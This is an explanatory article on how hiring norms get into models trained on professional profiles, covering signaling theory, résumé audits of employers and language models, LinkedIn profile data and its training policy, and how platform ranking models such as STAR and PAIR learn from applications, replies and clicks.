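# How models trained on professional profiles learn and reproduce hiring judgments

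## Hiring judgments, professional profiles and the models that read them

Employers and recruiting platforms use machine-learning models to sort job candidates, often before a person has looked at any application. Some of these models belong to networking and freelance platforms such as LinkedIn, which train them on members' professional profiles, the career records that members write themselves, listing their jobs, education and skills alongside a summary. Others are general-purpose language models, the kind behind chatbots, which recruiters use directly or through recruiting software to answer questions about a résumé. Both kinds apply hiring norms, which are regular tendencies to count some feature of a candidate, such as a degree or a famous employer, for or against that candidate. These norms are mostly unwritten. The models learn them from the career texts and recruiter behaviour in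 their training data, and researchers find them mostly by experiment, using methods that economists first developed to study human employers.

### Hiring as a guess from signals

An employer cannot know how productive a worker will be before hiring, and often not for a good while afterwards. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) therefore treats hiring as an investment under uncertainty and likens it to buying a lottery ticket. The employer can see an applicant's characteristics, which Spence divided into signals and indices. Signals, especially education, are characteristics that applicants can change by spending money or effort. Indices, such as race, sex and age, are outside the applicant's control. The employer uses experience with earlier hires who had the same combination of characteristics to estimate how productive an applicant is likely to be.

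A signal can only carry information if able workers need less money, time or effort to acquire it than other workers do. If everyone needed the same amount, everyone would make the same choice about acquiring it, and the employer would learn nothing.

A small example in the style of Spence shows how experience can confirm employers' faith in a degree that teaches nothing useful. Half the workers in a town produce 1 unit and half produce 2, with or without a degree. The degree costs the low-output workers 1.5 and the high-output workers, who find studying easier, 0.75. Employers happen to believe that graduates produce 2 and everyone else 1, and they pay accordingly. A low-output worker would be left with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 after taking the degree, which is less than the 1 they earn without it, so they don't enrol. A high-output worker is left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1, so they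 do. The employers then find that graduates do produce twice as much as their other workers, just as they believed.

In Spence's general version, *y* units of education cost the first group *y* and the second group *y*/2. Employers could demand any cut-off *y\** between 1 and 2 without experience contradicting them, because the first group would forgo the education (1 > 2 − *y\**) and the second would get it (2 − *y\**/2 > 1). A higher cut-off in this range sorts workers no better than a lower one and wastes more effort. In the example, everybody would be better off if degrees did not exist, because employers would then pay all workers the average of 1.5.

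A degree requirement can also persist when it gives employers no information about applicants. Suppose a degree costs everyone 0.4, and employers believe that people without one produce 1, while graduates are an ordinary mix of workers who produce 1.5 on average. Everyone enrols, because the 1.1 left after paying for the degree is more than the 1 they would get without it. Employers therefore never see an applicant without a degree and cannot test their belief.

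Indices such as sex enter through the same mechanism. Even if men and women have identical abilities and study costs, the two groups can settle at different education cut-offs and stay there when employers judge each applicant by the record of applicants of the same sex. Spence's illustration sets the cut-off at 1.1 for men and 1.9 for women, which leaves an able man with 1.45 after study costs and an equally able woman with 1.05. Spence did not need to assume prejudice to get this result.

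The numbers are invented, and Spence allowed that education may also make people more productive. His argument shows that a credential could sort people without teaching them the skill, but it doesn't estimate how much of a real degree is signal. This possibility is still a difficulty for anyone who trains a model on hiring records, because the records could show the same strong correlation between a credential and good performance whether the credential taught the skill or only sorted people.

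### What a line on a résumé can stand for

A line on a résumé can be evidence of ability, since a developer who has finished several projects in a programming framework can probably finish another. It can also signal status. The name of a selective university or celebrated employer shows that somebody else once picked this person, and a recruiter may value that regardless of what the person learned there. A prestige effect occurs when the standing of a school or employer changes a candidate's evaluation in a way that stated skills or achievements do not explain.

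Some details in an application are proxies for protected groups, meaning groups defined by race, sex, age or another trait on which the law forbids employers to discriminate. A high-school graduation date, for example, indicates an applicant's age but has little bearing on whether they can work a till. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters put such dates on fictitious applications for entry-level jobs. Employers contacted applicants whose dates implied an age over 40 about 0.6 percentage points less often than younger ones.

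Many features do several of these things at once. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, randomly assigned home addresses to fictitious applicants and found that an address in a wealthier, better-educated or whiter neighbourhood brought more callbacks. An address is poor evidence of clerical skill, but it suggests wealth and, in a segregated city, race. A rise in callbacks does not by itself show which of these employers responded to.

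What a feature signals also depends on the job. Spence expected that a characteristic might work as a signal for one kind of job but not another, and the experiment by Kline and colleagues offers a plausible example. Half of their applicants held an associate degree, a two-year college qualification, but the degree made no detectable difference to whether these employers contacted an applicant.

### Two kinds of model

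A platform ranking model is one that a recruiting platform trains on its own profiles and its users' behaviour to rank candidates or jobs. The training label is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, such as an application, a click or a reply to a recruiter. Because models need numerical input, developers commonly convert text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text so that similar texts lie close together. "Backend developer" and "server-side engineer" have no words in common, but a good embedding places them close together.

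In Spence's account, an employer eventually sees what a new hire produces and can correct a mistaken belief. A platform often sees much less, so the choice of label matters. If the label is a recruiter's click or an applicant's reply, the model learns what recruiters and applicants respond to, and the feedback cycle can repeat indefinitely without any information about anyone's work.

General-purpose language models can make hiring judgments without being trained specifically for recruitment. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Post-training then shapes how it behaves, for example by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. The user supplies the hiring task in a prompt, and the model applies whatever it has learned about careers. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. A platform that fine-tunes a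 language model on its own recruiting data has in effect built a platform ranking model.

A single business can use both a recommender and a general-purpose model. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) describes a large European freelance marketplace whose recommender ranks freelancers from their profiles, their history on the platform, the client's characteristics and the project description. The marketplace also uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google. The researchers, who work at the freelance company Malt, gave Gemini synthetic profiles and project briefs and asked it to rate the probability of hiring on a ten-point scale. They built 10,800 profiles and 16 briefs from every combination of a fixed set of attributes, which makes 172,800 pairs. Long experience and high rates tend to occur together in real profiles but vary independently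 in the synthetic set, so the researchers could measure an implicit weight for each attribute, which is the change in the model's score when that attribute changes and all others stay fixed.

Such an experiment can establish that a general-purpose model has a norm, but not where the norm came from. Developers do not disclose how much professional-profile text these models were trained on. If one of them favours candidates from famous firms, the preference may come from scraped profiles, job advertisements, career advice, business journalism or post-training. A platform, by contrast, knows which profiles and labels went into its own model. Findings about one kind of model therefore do not apply to the other without separate evidence.

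### The paired-résumé audit

Ordinary employment data cannot establish whether employers treat two groups differently, because employers see things about applicants that surveys leave out. Researchers used to send matched actors to interviews, but no two actors match in everything, the actors know the purpose of the study, and the method is expensive. In a paired-résumé audit, researchers instead write fictitious applications that are alike except for one cue, usually the name, and compare the decisions. The callback gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the rates at which the two groups are advanced.

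Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, clerical, administrative and customer-service jobs. They chose names from Massachusetts birth certificates that were far more common among one race than the other, then asked people in public places in Chicago which race each name suggested and dropped the ambiguous ones. Most advertisements received two stronger and two weaker résumés, with a Black-sounding name on one of each. Applicants with White-sounding names had to send about 10 résumés to get a callback and those with Black-sounding names about 15. White-sounding names therefore drew roughly 50% more callbacks, about the same gain as from eight additional years of experience. Stronger résumés raised callbacks by nearly 30% for White-sounding names and by less for Black-sounding ones.

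Names such as Lakisha and Jamal also suggest social class, which may play some part in callback rates, but the evidence better supports race as the explanation. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared the callback rate for each first name with the education of mothers who had given it, and found little relationship. Kline and colleagues, with far more data, could not detect any difference in callback rates between first names within the same race and sex.

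The experiment by Kline and colleagues is the stronger benchmark for large employers today. They sent 83,643 applications to 108 of the biggest US companies, sampling up to 125 entry-level jobs per company, each in a different county. Each job normally received four pairs of applications, spaced a day or two apart, with one applicant in each pair given a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1% of the White-named applicants and 23.0% of the Black-named ones. The raw gap rounds to 2.0 percentage points, and the headline estimate, which adjusts for other characteristics, is 2.1. Among the 72 companies included in every wave, the gap is 2.2.

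Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), who ran the same kind of audit on fourteen language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, attribute a lower figure to Kline and colleagues, a gap of 1.6 points after adjustment for employer and occupation. The choice of figure affects how models compare with human employers. The 2.12-point gap that Gao and colleagues measured in a 2023 model is larger than the human gap if that gap is 1.6 points, but about the same if it is 2.1. The headline estimate of 2.1 points is the safer basis for comparison.

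The racial gap varied between companies with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, nearly as large as the average gap, and the most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for almost half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gap between the sexes was practically zero, but some companies clearly favoured men and others women. Kline and colleagues also compared the outside vendors that run companies' hiring websites and found little variation between them, which suggests that screening software did not produce the differences between companies. The experiment covers only the first contact for entry-level work, not interviews, offers or senior posts.

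A human recruiter who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so researchers auditing people also vary the work histories and layouts, and rely on random assignment to even out those differences over thousands of applications. A language model that receives each application in a fresh session has no record of the previous one, so Gao and colleagues could submit copies that differed only in the applicant's name.

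### The adverse impact ratio

A callback gap can look quite different in percentage points than in relative terms. The gap was about 3.2 points in the 2004 experiment, as Gao and colleagues report it, and 2.1 in the later one. In relative terms, the advantage of a White-sounding name fell from about 50% to 9%, largely because employers called back a much larger share of applicants in the later experiment.

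US employment regulators use the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. The ratio is 23.0 ÷ 25.1, or about 0.92, for the experiment by Kline and colleagues, and one in fifteen divided by one in ten, or about 0.67, for Bertrand and Mullainathan's. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978) of the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces employment-discrimination law, generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, and only Bertrand and Mullainathan's falls below that threshold.

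Passing the four-fifths test does not rule out adverse impact. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference may still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on few people. The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. If 25% of one group and 23% of another advance, the ratio is 0.92. If 5% and 3% advance, the gap is still two percentage points, but the ratio is 0.6.

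A low ratio also does not show that the employer measured the wrong thing. The guidelines let an employer defend a procedure that has an adverse impact by showing its validity, the degree to which a score reflects the qualifications or job performance it is supposed to measure. The employer can show that scores correlate with job performance, that the test samples the work itself, or that it measures a trait known to matter for that work. The EEOC has been moving to withdraw its guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the agency's 2026 agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027 and would not affect other agencies' use of the guidelines.

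## What professional profiles record and leave out

People usually write professional profiles to attract employers, clients or contacts. The profiles lack the job-performance records that an employer could use to validate a hiring procedure. A model trained on them can learn how successful careers are presented, but not who was good at the job.

### The fields of a profile

*PAIR* (Shangguan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a LinkedIn system that recommends the profiles of paying members to other people on the site. The system combines each profile's headline, summary, positions, education, skills, certifications, patents, honours, publications and languages into one text, and cuts the text off at the model's length limit. The candidate pool excludes members who have not filled in these fields. The system does not rank job applicants, though its users include recruiters looking for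 candidates.

Each field favours some people over others for reasons that may have little to do with ability:

| Field | What helps a member | What stays invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | A title or employer that strangers recognise | What the person does all day |
| Summary | Fluent writing and a willingness to praise oneself | Whether colleagues would agree |
| Positions | Known employers, rising titles, unbroken dates | How good the work was and why the job ended |
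| Education | A finished degree from a selective institution | What the person learned there |
| Skills | A long list in the platform's standard vocabulary | How well the person does any of it |
| Certifications, patents, honours, publications | An occupation that hands these out | Equally good work in one that doesn't |
| Connections | Contacts at prominent firms | How well the contacts know the person |

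Someone who spent three years nursing a parent has a three-year gap between jobs on their profile. They can explain the gap in the summary, but that means telling strangers the reason. Unpaid bookkeeping for a family shop may not look like a position, and few people list the jobs they failed to get.

Profiles leave out rejections, which affects what a model learns from them. If employers routinely turn away good applicants from little-known colleges, profiles will show few graduates of those colleges in the better jobs, and a model that learns to predict job titles from education will pick up the pattern. The profiles contain no evidence that the rejected applicants would have done well.

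Profiles don't record job performance, so people who analyse them use a substitute. *LinkedIn Profile Characteristics and Professional Success Indicators* (Eneye, Malla and Paudel, 2025) defined success as promotions, followers and the speed of career progression. Its models predicted promotions almost perfectly, but one input was a progression rate calculated from the number of promotions, so the accuracy means very little. For follower counts, the most important input was a "beauty score" for the profile photo.

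### Who joins

Professional networks represent some groups of workers better than others. *Bridging the Divide* (2025), a review of gender gaps in data science and AI, cites a global study of LinkedIn that found women under-represented in Africa, the Middle East and South Asia. They were also under-represented at older ages, and in software, manufacturing and finance. *Professional Gender Gaps Across US Cities* (2018) covered 20 cities and found that gender gaps varied little between cities but a good deal between industries, with high technology among the most unbalanced.

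Who appears on a professional networking site depends partly on who works where and partly on who chooses to join, and the people who join may not be typical of their group. In *Gender Gaps in Online Social Connectivity, Promotion and Relocation Reports on LinkedIn*, Kalhor, Gardner and colleagues (2023) used the audience estimates that LinkedIn gives advertisers to study almost 10 million members in the US and UK technology sector in mid-2021. There were fewer women than men, and the women were younger and more junior, with half of them aged 25 to 34.

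Women in technology reported recent promotions on LinkedIn more often than men did. Adjusted for age, 1,173 of every 100,000 women reported one, compared with 1,101 of every 100,000 men. Adjusted for seniority instead, the figures were 1,259 and 1,060. The relative differences are 6.5% and 18.8%, but the absolute differences are at most a fifth of a percentage point, and the data don't show whether women were promoted more often or only announced it more often. Kalhor and colleagues suggest that high-achieving women may be more likely to join LinkedIn. If so, a model trained on these profiles would learn from women who are more successful than the average woman in technology, and would misjudge how the rest fare.

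Women were less likely than men to have a contact at Facebook, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft or Google, even though the study left out people who worked at those companies. People with such a contact reported promotions more often, and this association was stronger for women.

Outside researchers often use whatever profile data they can get, which may be even more lopsided. The 62,706 profiles that Eneye and colleagues downloaded from Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets, were 76.2% male and 76.4% White. Anyone who trained a model on the file would be using that mix, though it isn't an estimate of LinkedIn's membership.

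None of these studies measures social class. A profile has no field for parents' occupation or family money, so researchers would have to guess class from details such as schools and unpaid internships.

### How members describe themselves

People with similar careers fill in their profiles differently. *Are There Gender Differences in Professional Self-Promotion?* (Altenburger, De and colleagues, 2017) used LinkedIn's own data to compare the profiles of women and men from nine leading US MBA programmes, matched on location, industry, graduation year and years of work before the degree.

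Women were generally less likely to write a summary. At Dartmouth, the odds that a woman had one were 0.53 times the odds for a comparable man. If half the men had a summary, about 35% of the women would. At several schools, women were also less likely to describe their jobs. The honours section, which takes short separate entries, showed no gap at any school.

At most schools women and men were equally likely to list at least one skill, and at a few women were more likely to. But among people who listed any, women listed fewer at six of the nine schools. The gap ranged from roughly 6% at Harvard (16.3 skills against 17.4) to 13% at Wharton (16.6 against 19.0). Quartz reported that LinkedIn's own analysis found an 11% gap among US members with similar occupations and experience. The analysis also found that men often delete their junior roles, which makes their careers look as if they started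 at a higher level.

Members who list fewer skills could get less attention, because recruiters search by skill. LinkedIn reports that members with five or more skills get up to 17 times as many profile views as those with fewer. This is only a correlation, and members who keep their profiles up to date probably attract more views for other reasons too.

The evidence that women present themselves more modestly than men is mixed. LinkedIn found that women write shorter summaries, while Altenburger and colleagues found no difference in length among the MBA graduates who wrote one. Kalhor and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which women filled in more sections and wrote more text. Women and senior members in that study also interacted more widely on the site, including through validated skills. An earlier study found that men were more likely to give and receive recommendations, but it could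 not control for industry. *Professional Gender Gaps Across US Cities* summarises a study of 480 profiles from one US city, in which women more often signalled emotion and men more often signalled status. The matched MBA comparison is good evidence about graduates of elite business schools, but it is unknown how far its findings apply to electricians or to members in India.

### From fields to measures of standing

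A platform can combine profiles with what other members do to calculate who counts as an expert, instead of taking the profiles at face value. *Personalized Expertise Search at LinkedIn* (Ha-Thuc, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2016) explains how LinkedIn did this when it had about 350 million members and 40,000 standardised skills. At the time, the system handled nearly all searches for skills on LinkedIn's homepage and in its recruiting product.

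For each skill on a member's profile, the model estimated the probability that the member was an expert in it. It used these features:

- Seniority: years since graduation, or the experience that people typically need to reach the member's job title.
- Popularity: page views and endorsements, sometimes weighted so that an endorsement from a much-endorsed person counts for more.
- Influence: how much other members engage with the person's articles.
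- Authority: words in the job title such as "principal" or "director".
- Desirability: how often recruiters and hiring managers contact the member about jobs.
- Relevance: how well the skill fits the rest of the profile.

Only relevance is about the skill itself. The others mostly measure rank and attention, which may well correlate with expertise but are not the same thing.

The training examples made the overlap worse. The engineers collected known experts from lists of conference speakers, open-source contributors and popular LinkedIn authors, and added members who were very senior or in demand, expecting them to be experts too. The non-experts included ordinary members paired with random skills. Crowd workers then checked the examples. Seniority and demand therefore helped to decide who was labeled an expert, and the model also used them to predict expertise, so they were bound to appear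 predictive. A member whom recruiters had often contacted could also rise in later searches and attract still more messages.

The next step estimated members' scores for skills they had not listed. Members could list at most 50 of the 40,000 skills, so about 99.9% of the possible scores were unknown. The system gave each member and each skill a short list of numbers. To estimate a member's score for a skill, it multiplied the matching entries in their two lists and added up the results. It chose the numbers to fit the known scores closely, and treated each unknown score as a zero with less weight.

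Suppose a member's numbers are (3, 0.5), those for statistics are (1, 0) and those for data mining are (0.9, 0.2). The member scores 3 for statistics and 2.7 + 0.1 = 2.8 for data mining, despite not having listed it. This could help people who list too few skills, as long as they list some related ones. Someone who lists no skills scores zero for everything, because their numbers are fitted only to zeros.

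LinkedIn's search has changed a great deal since 2016. In a system like *PAIR*, a language model processes the profile text directly, so engineers no longer need to define "authority" by hand. But the text still includes titles and employers, and the model can learn its own version of authority from users' clicks.

### Distortions that reappear in a language model

The women in the LinkedIn technology data were younger than the men. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (*Nature*, 2025), Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan found the same association across the internet, even though the US census shows no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. Women appeared younger than men in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, and the gap was widest for occupations with high status and pay. Text had the same slant. In GPT-2 Large, an early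 OpenAI model, social categories more strongly associated with men were also more strongly associated with older age, with a correlation of 0.87 across 3,495 categories.

To see whether this affects hiring tasks, the researchers had GPT-4o mini, a later OpenAI model, write résumés in June 2024. They used 54 occupations and 32 names, half female and half male, matched for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. The model wrote 20 résumés for each combination of name and occupation, 34,560 in total. After controlling for occupation and name, the researchers found that the women on these résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience. Résumés the model wrote without a name fell in between, so it was making women younger and men older.

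The researchers then told the model to score the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and each extra year of age raised men's scores by about 0.04 points more than women's. Over thirty years that adds up to 1.2 points, which is small but could change the ranking of applicants with close scores. Older men got the highest scores, but among young applicants, women scored higher than men.

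The writing results are more convincing than the scoring results. The model graded résumés it had written itself, in which age, experience and wording all varied together, so a higher score for an older man may partly reflect the longer career the model had invented for him. A paired-résumé audit would have held that career fixed. Real applicants also supply their own dates, so invented ones matter more when an applicant asks a model to draft a résumé and doesn't check it closely.

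The experiment shows that a general-purpose model can write a false belief about careers into a job application when nobody has asked it to consider age. It does not show that professional profiles caused the pattern. The text models in the study learned from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit, Google News and Twitter, and Guilbeault and colleagues leave open how the association gets into online media and models.

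### LinkedIn's policy on training with member data

LinkedIn trains generative models on profiles. Fortune (2024) reported that members noticed a setting for this in September 2024, and that it was on by default. 404 Media found that the company had started the training before changing its terms of service (*LinkedIn Is Training AI on User Data Before Updating Its Terms*). Regulators objected, and LinkedIn stopped using UK members' data that month, according to the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator (*Our statement on changes to LinkedIn AI data policy*, 2024). It stopped using Hong Kong members' data on 11 October, according to the city's privacy commissioner, the PCPD (*LinkedIn Will Commence Using Users' Personal Data for Training Generative AI Models*, 2025).

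On 3 November 2025, LinkedIn resumed training on these members' data, along with data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Canada. It was already using US members' data, Bloomberg Law reported in *LinkedIn Returns to Training AI Models on EU and UK Users' Data* (2025). Ireland's data-protection regulator, the DPC (2025), had persuaded the company to use less personal data from a shorter period and to filter out some sensitive material, such as trade-union content. The DPC saw no need for further action at that point, but stressed that it had not approved the training or found it compliant.

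According to the marketing news site PPC Land's summary of LinkedIn's documentation, the company may use members' names, photos, jobs, education, skills, endorsements and recommendations for training, as well as their posts, saved résumés and answers to screening questions. It excludes private messages, salary data that members provide, and application data that it can attribute to a specific member. LinkedIn has connected the training with hiring. Social Media Today quotes the company as saying that its generative features can help employers find members.

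LinkedIn members can stop their data from being used for content-creation models by turning off "Data for Generative AI Improvement" in their privacy settings. Data that LinkedIn has already used stays in the models, as City AM noted in *LinkedIn to train AI on UK members' profiles*. The setting also does not cover models that don't generate content, including those for personalisation. PPC Land reports that members must object to those through a separate form, so turning off the generative setting alone may leave a profile in the data for ranking models.

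It is less clear what Microsoft, LinkedIn's owner, does with the data. Sifaoui, Naidu and Schneider, in *LinkedIn shares data with Microsoft and its subsidiaries to train AI models*, quote UK terms that allow the data to be used to train and evaluate Microsoft's models. PPC Land reports that LinkedIn will not share UK and European members' data with Microsoft for training without further notice. Terms of service set out what a company may do with profiles, so they can't show which ones were used to train a given model.

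Other developers' training sets are harder still to trace, because profiles also leave LinkedIn without its permission. Smalley (2026), in *LinkedIn wins court order blocking mass scraping of user data*, reports that in September 2026 a California judge finalised a settlement between LinkedIn and two software firms, ProAPIs and Netswift. LinkedIn had accused the firms of creating millions of fake accounts, each of which could copy hundreds of profiles before LinkedIn blocked it. The firms agreed to stop scraping and selling the data and to delete what they had. The case shows that scraped profiles were being sold, but not whether any language model developer bought them.

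## How recruiting platforms train models to rank candidates

LinkedIn already has its members' profiles and a log of what members and recruiters do with them. To build a ranking model, its engineers train the model to predict, from a profile and a job, whether the member applied or replied. They adjust it until its predictions fit the log, so the logged behaviour determines which profile features count in a candidate's favour.

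### From a profile to a short list

A large model is too slow to read every profile for every search, so platforms filter them in stages. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company now searches for jobs and people. A retrieval stage converts the query into an embedding, compares it with the embeddings of up to 1.3 billion documents and keeps the best thousand. A ranking stage then runs a more accurate model on the top 250.

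Retrieval is the cruder of the two stages, but if it drops someone by mistake, the ranking model never scores that person. In PAIR, which LinkedIn uses to recommend the profiles of paying members, retrieval selects about 100 people and the user sees four of them, according to Shangguan and colleagues.

Several of the systems described here rank jobs for members, not candidates for recruiters. The tasks are closely linked because a platform can use the same embeddings for both, and a member who never sees a job is unlikely to apply for it.

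### Learning from applications

*A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (Liu, Shen et al., 2025) describes STAR, a LinkedIn system that produces embeddings for several of the company's ranking models. Many recommenders first match each job title or employer to an entry in a fixed list. This works poorly for titles such as "Managing Director", which can mean a director or a vice-president, and for new occupations such as "LLM Tutor". STAR's encoder, a version of the open 7-billion-parameter language model Mistral, takes the text almost as the member wrote it. School and employer names therefore enter as words, together with whatever Mistral learned about them in pretraining.

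Each training example is a member and a job, and the steps are the same every time:

1. The encoder turns the job posting into one embedding and the member's profile and résumé into others.
2. A few small layers combine the embeddings into a probability that the member applied.
3. A formula called the loss compares this probability with the training label, which is 1 if the member applied and 0 if not.
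4. The training software adjusts the model slightly to make the loss smaller.

STAR's loss has two terms. Write *p* for the predicted probability and *y* for the label. The prediction term is

*L*₁ = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

If the model predicts a 0.8 probability that a member will apply and the member does, the loss term is −log 0.8, or about 0.22. If the member does not apply, the term is −log 0.2, or about 1.61. Confident mistakes produce a large loss, so training gradually moves the model toward probabilities that fit the logged outcomes.

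The contrastive term concerns the embeddings themselves. For each application, the software looks through the other members in the same batch of examples and picks a near miss, the one whose embedding is closest to the job's while still being less close than the applicant's. Write *s* for the similarity between the job and the applicant, and *s*′ for the similarity between the job and the near miss. Then

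*L*₂ = −log [exp(*s*/τ) / (exp(*s*/τ) + exp(*s*′/τ))]

where τ controls how sharply the term reacts to a difference. With *s* = 0.6, *s*′ = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, it equals 0.31. If training pushes the near miss away until *s*′ is 0.2, it falls to 0.02. The full loss is *L*₁ + λ*L*₂, where λ sets the weight of the contrastive term. The near miss might be perfectly suited to the job and never have seen it, but the formula pushes them away all the same.

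Liu and colleagues chose applications as the label because people usually consider their qualifications and career plans before applying, whereas a click may show only curiosity. Applications are 16 times rarer than clicks and skips, but the team trained the encoder on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, 4.5 million in all, which kept training to two days.

Whether someone applies for a job also depends on their confidence. If good candidates from little-known colleges don't apply to a prestigious firm because they assume it will reject them, the model learns that such jobs don't suit people like them.

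Most of the improvement from training the encoder came from the labels. Liu and colleagues measured the results by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they trained only the small final layers and left the encoder unchanged, the AUC was 0.69. Training the encoder on the labels raised it to 0.73, and the contrastive term added only 0.003. Much of the ability to predict who applies for what was therefore already in the language model before it was trained on LinkedIn's logs.

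### Learning from replies

STAR then places the embeddings in a graph of members, jobs, recruiters and courses, with 763 million nodes and 12.3 billion links. A link can represent an event, such as an application or an accepted message, or an attribute, such as a skill. A graph neural network computes each node's embedding partly from those of its neighbours. A member's embedding can therefore depend on what they have in common with other people and who has already approached them, as well as on what they wrote.

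The graph model learns several tasks at once. For job recommendations, the positive examples are jobs the member applied to, and the negative examples are jobs they saw but skipped or dismissed. For recruiters, the model predicts whether a candidate matches and whether they will answer an InMail, a message recruiters can send to members they don't know. Another task, for paying job seekers, treats an application as a success if a recruiter then emails, messages or phones the applicant.

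Predicting which candidates will reply makes commercial sense, because recruiters waste time writing to people who ignore them. But ranking by these predictions mixes suitability with availability. A well-qualified nurse who is happy in her job may be less likely to reply, and so rank below a less qualified nurse who is bored with hers.

LinkedIn tested the system by giving it to a random half of its members. Applications rose by 1.5%, replies to recruiters by 2.7% and positive ratings of applicants by 2.4%, while rejections fell by 5.5%. These are good results for a marketplace, but they don't show whether employers hired better people.

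Liu and colleagues also compared the model's AUC across groups defined by gender, seniority, location and urgency of job search, and found every group within an acceptable range. Similar AUCs for women and men mean that the model ranks likely applications above unlikely ones about equally well for both. But a model that shows women worse-paid jobs could also produce similar AUCs if women apply for the jobs they see. LinkedIn has a separate method for adjusting the gender mix of recruiters' search results, but it changes the finished ranking, not the labels.

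### Behaviour as text, and clicks on people

Engineers usually have to turn behaviour into numbers, such as applications per week, before a model can use it. *360Brew* (Sanjabi and Firooz, 2025) describes an experimental LinkedIn model that takes descriptions of behaviour in sentences instead. The model is a version of Mixtral, an open language model, trained further on LinkedIn's profiles, job descriptions, posts and interaction logs. It has 150 billion parameters and can do more than 30 prediction tasks. In tests on past data, it matched or beat the specialised models LinkedIn was using.

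A sample prompt describes an invented software engineer at Google who has applied for a job at Meta and viewed one at AMD. The model must predict whether this person will apply to Apple. Its instructions are to focus on skills, location and years of experience, and to give a weight of 30% to the match between profile and job and 70% to the member's past behaviour. A hiring norm can enter such a system as a plain instruction, but training rewards the model for predicting what members did, so the stated weights may not determine its answers.

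360Brew outperformed the older models most for members with little recorded behaviour. For them, the model has to rely more on the profile and on what it has learned about other people's careers. This helps newcomers, who would otherwise get poor recommendations, but it also means the model may judge them more by generalisations about people with similar profiles.

PAIR is trained on users' clicks on other people's profiles. Shangguan and colleagues noticed that an engineer who is looking for work clicks on recruiters and hiring managers rather than other engineers, so similarity between profiles is a poor guide to whom someone wants to see. They therefore trained the model to rank a clicked profile above three others, preferably ones the user had seen at the same time and ignored. In a live test, clicks rose by 7.5%. The data don't record whether users learned anything from the people they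 clicked on.

### What the labels record

| Model and task | A positive label records | A negative label can also mean |
|---|---|---|
| STAR, jobs for members | The member applied | They expected a rejection |
| STAR, candidates for recruiters | The candidate replied | They were happy where they were |
| STAR, jobs for paying members | A recruiter got in touch after an application | The recruiter had already filled the job |
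| PAIR, people to look at | The user clicked on a profile | Another profile caught their eye |

None of these labels records who did a job well. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, makes the same point about missing applications. A person who didn't apply may never have seen the job, may not have wanted it, may have thought they had no chance, or may have been unsuitable. The log doesn't distinguish between these reasons, so a missing application doesn't show that the person was unsuitable.

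Platforms collect clicks by the million, but offers and hires, which are better labels, are rare and come months later. Choosing a rarer label changes the ranking. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) compares ranking vacancies by job seekers' preferences with ranking them by predicted hiring. Job seekers had a better chance of being hired for the top vacancy in the hiring ranking than for the top one in the preference ranking, though the chance was still not large. A hire is closer than a click to what an employer wants to know, but it still records the employer's choice rather than the new employee's performance.

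Developers can also pay experts to rate profiles. *When LLM meets Fuzzy-TOPSIS for Personnel Selection through Automated Profile Analysis* (Hoque, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on senior professionals' ratings of 100 LinkedIn profiles of software developers. The model reproduced the ratings with up to 91% accuracy. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers expanded the 100 profiles to 10,000 samples by paraphrasing before splitting them into training and test sets, so versions of one profile could end up in both. Even an accurate model of this kind would only predict what those experts would think of a profile.

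### How a preference becomes a score

Suppose a platform's members are all equally able, and half of them have worked for a famous employer. Recruiters message 12% of this first group and 6% of the second. Each member who gets a message has a 30% chance of replying. The platform labels members who reply as 1 and all others as 0, including those who never got a message. Then 0.12 × 0.30 = 3.6% of the first group get a positive label, compared with 0.06 × 0.30 = 1.8% of the second.

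A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies, so a calibrated model has to predict 3.6% and 1.8%. Many models add up the effects of different features as log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Here the log-odds are

log(0.036/0.964) = −3.29 and log(0.018/0.982) = −4.00

The difference, 0.71, is the bonus the model learns for the employer's name. The bonus matches the data, since people with that employer on their profiles do produce twice as many replies per person. But the whole difference comes from whom recruiters choose to write to, not from candidates' ability or willingness to answer.

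Balancing the data, as STAR's engineers did, would not remove the bonus. Randomly discarding negative examples multiplies both groups' odds by the same factor, so the difference in log-odds stays at 0.71.

The bonus in this example arises only because members who received no message count as negatives. If the platform trained only on members who had received one, it would find 36 replies to 120 messages in one group and 18 replies to 60 in the other. Both rates are 30%, so the bonus would disappear. It is unclear which method LinkedIn uses. Liu and colleagues write that the negatives for the recruiter task come from pairs of recruiter and candidate with no reply, which could either include or exclude candidates who were never messaged.

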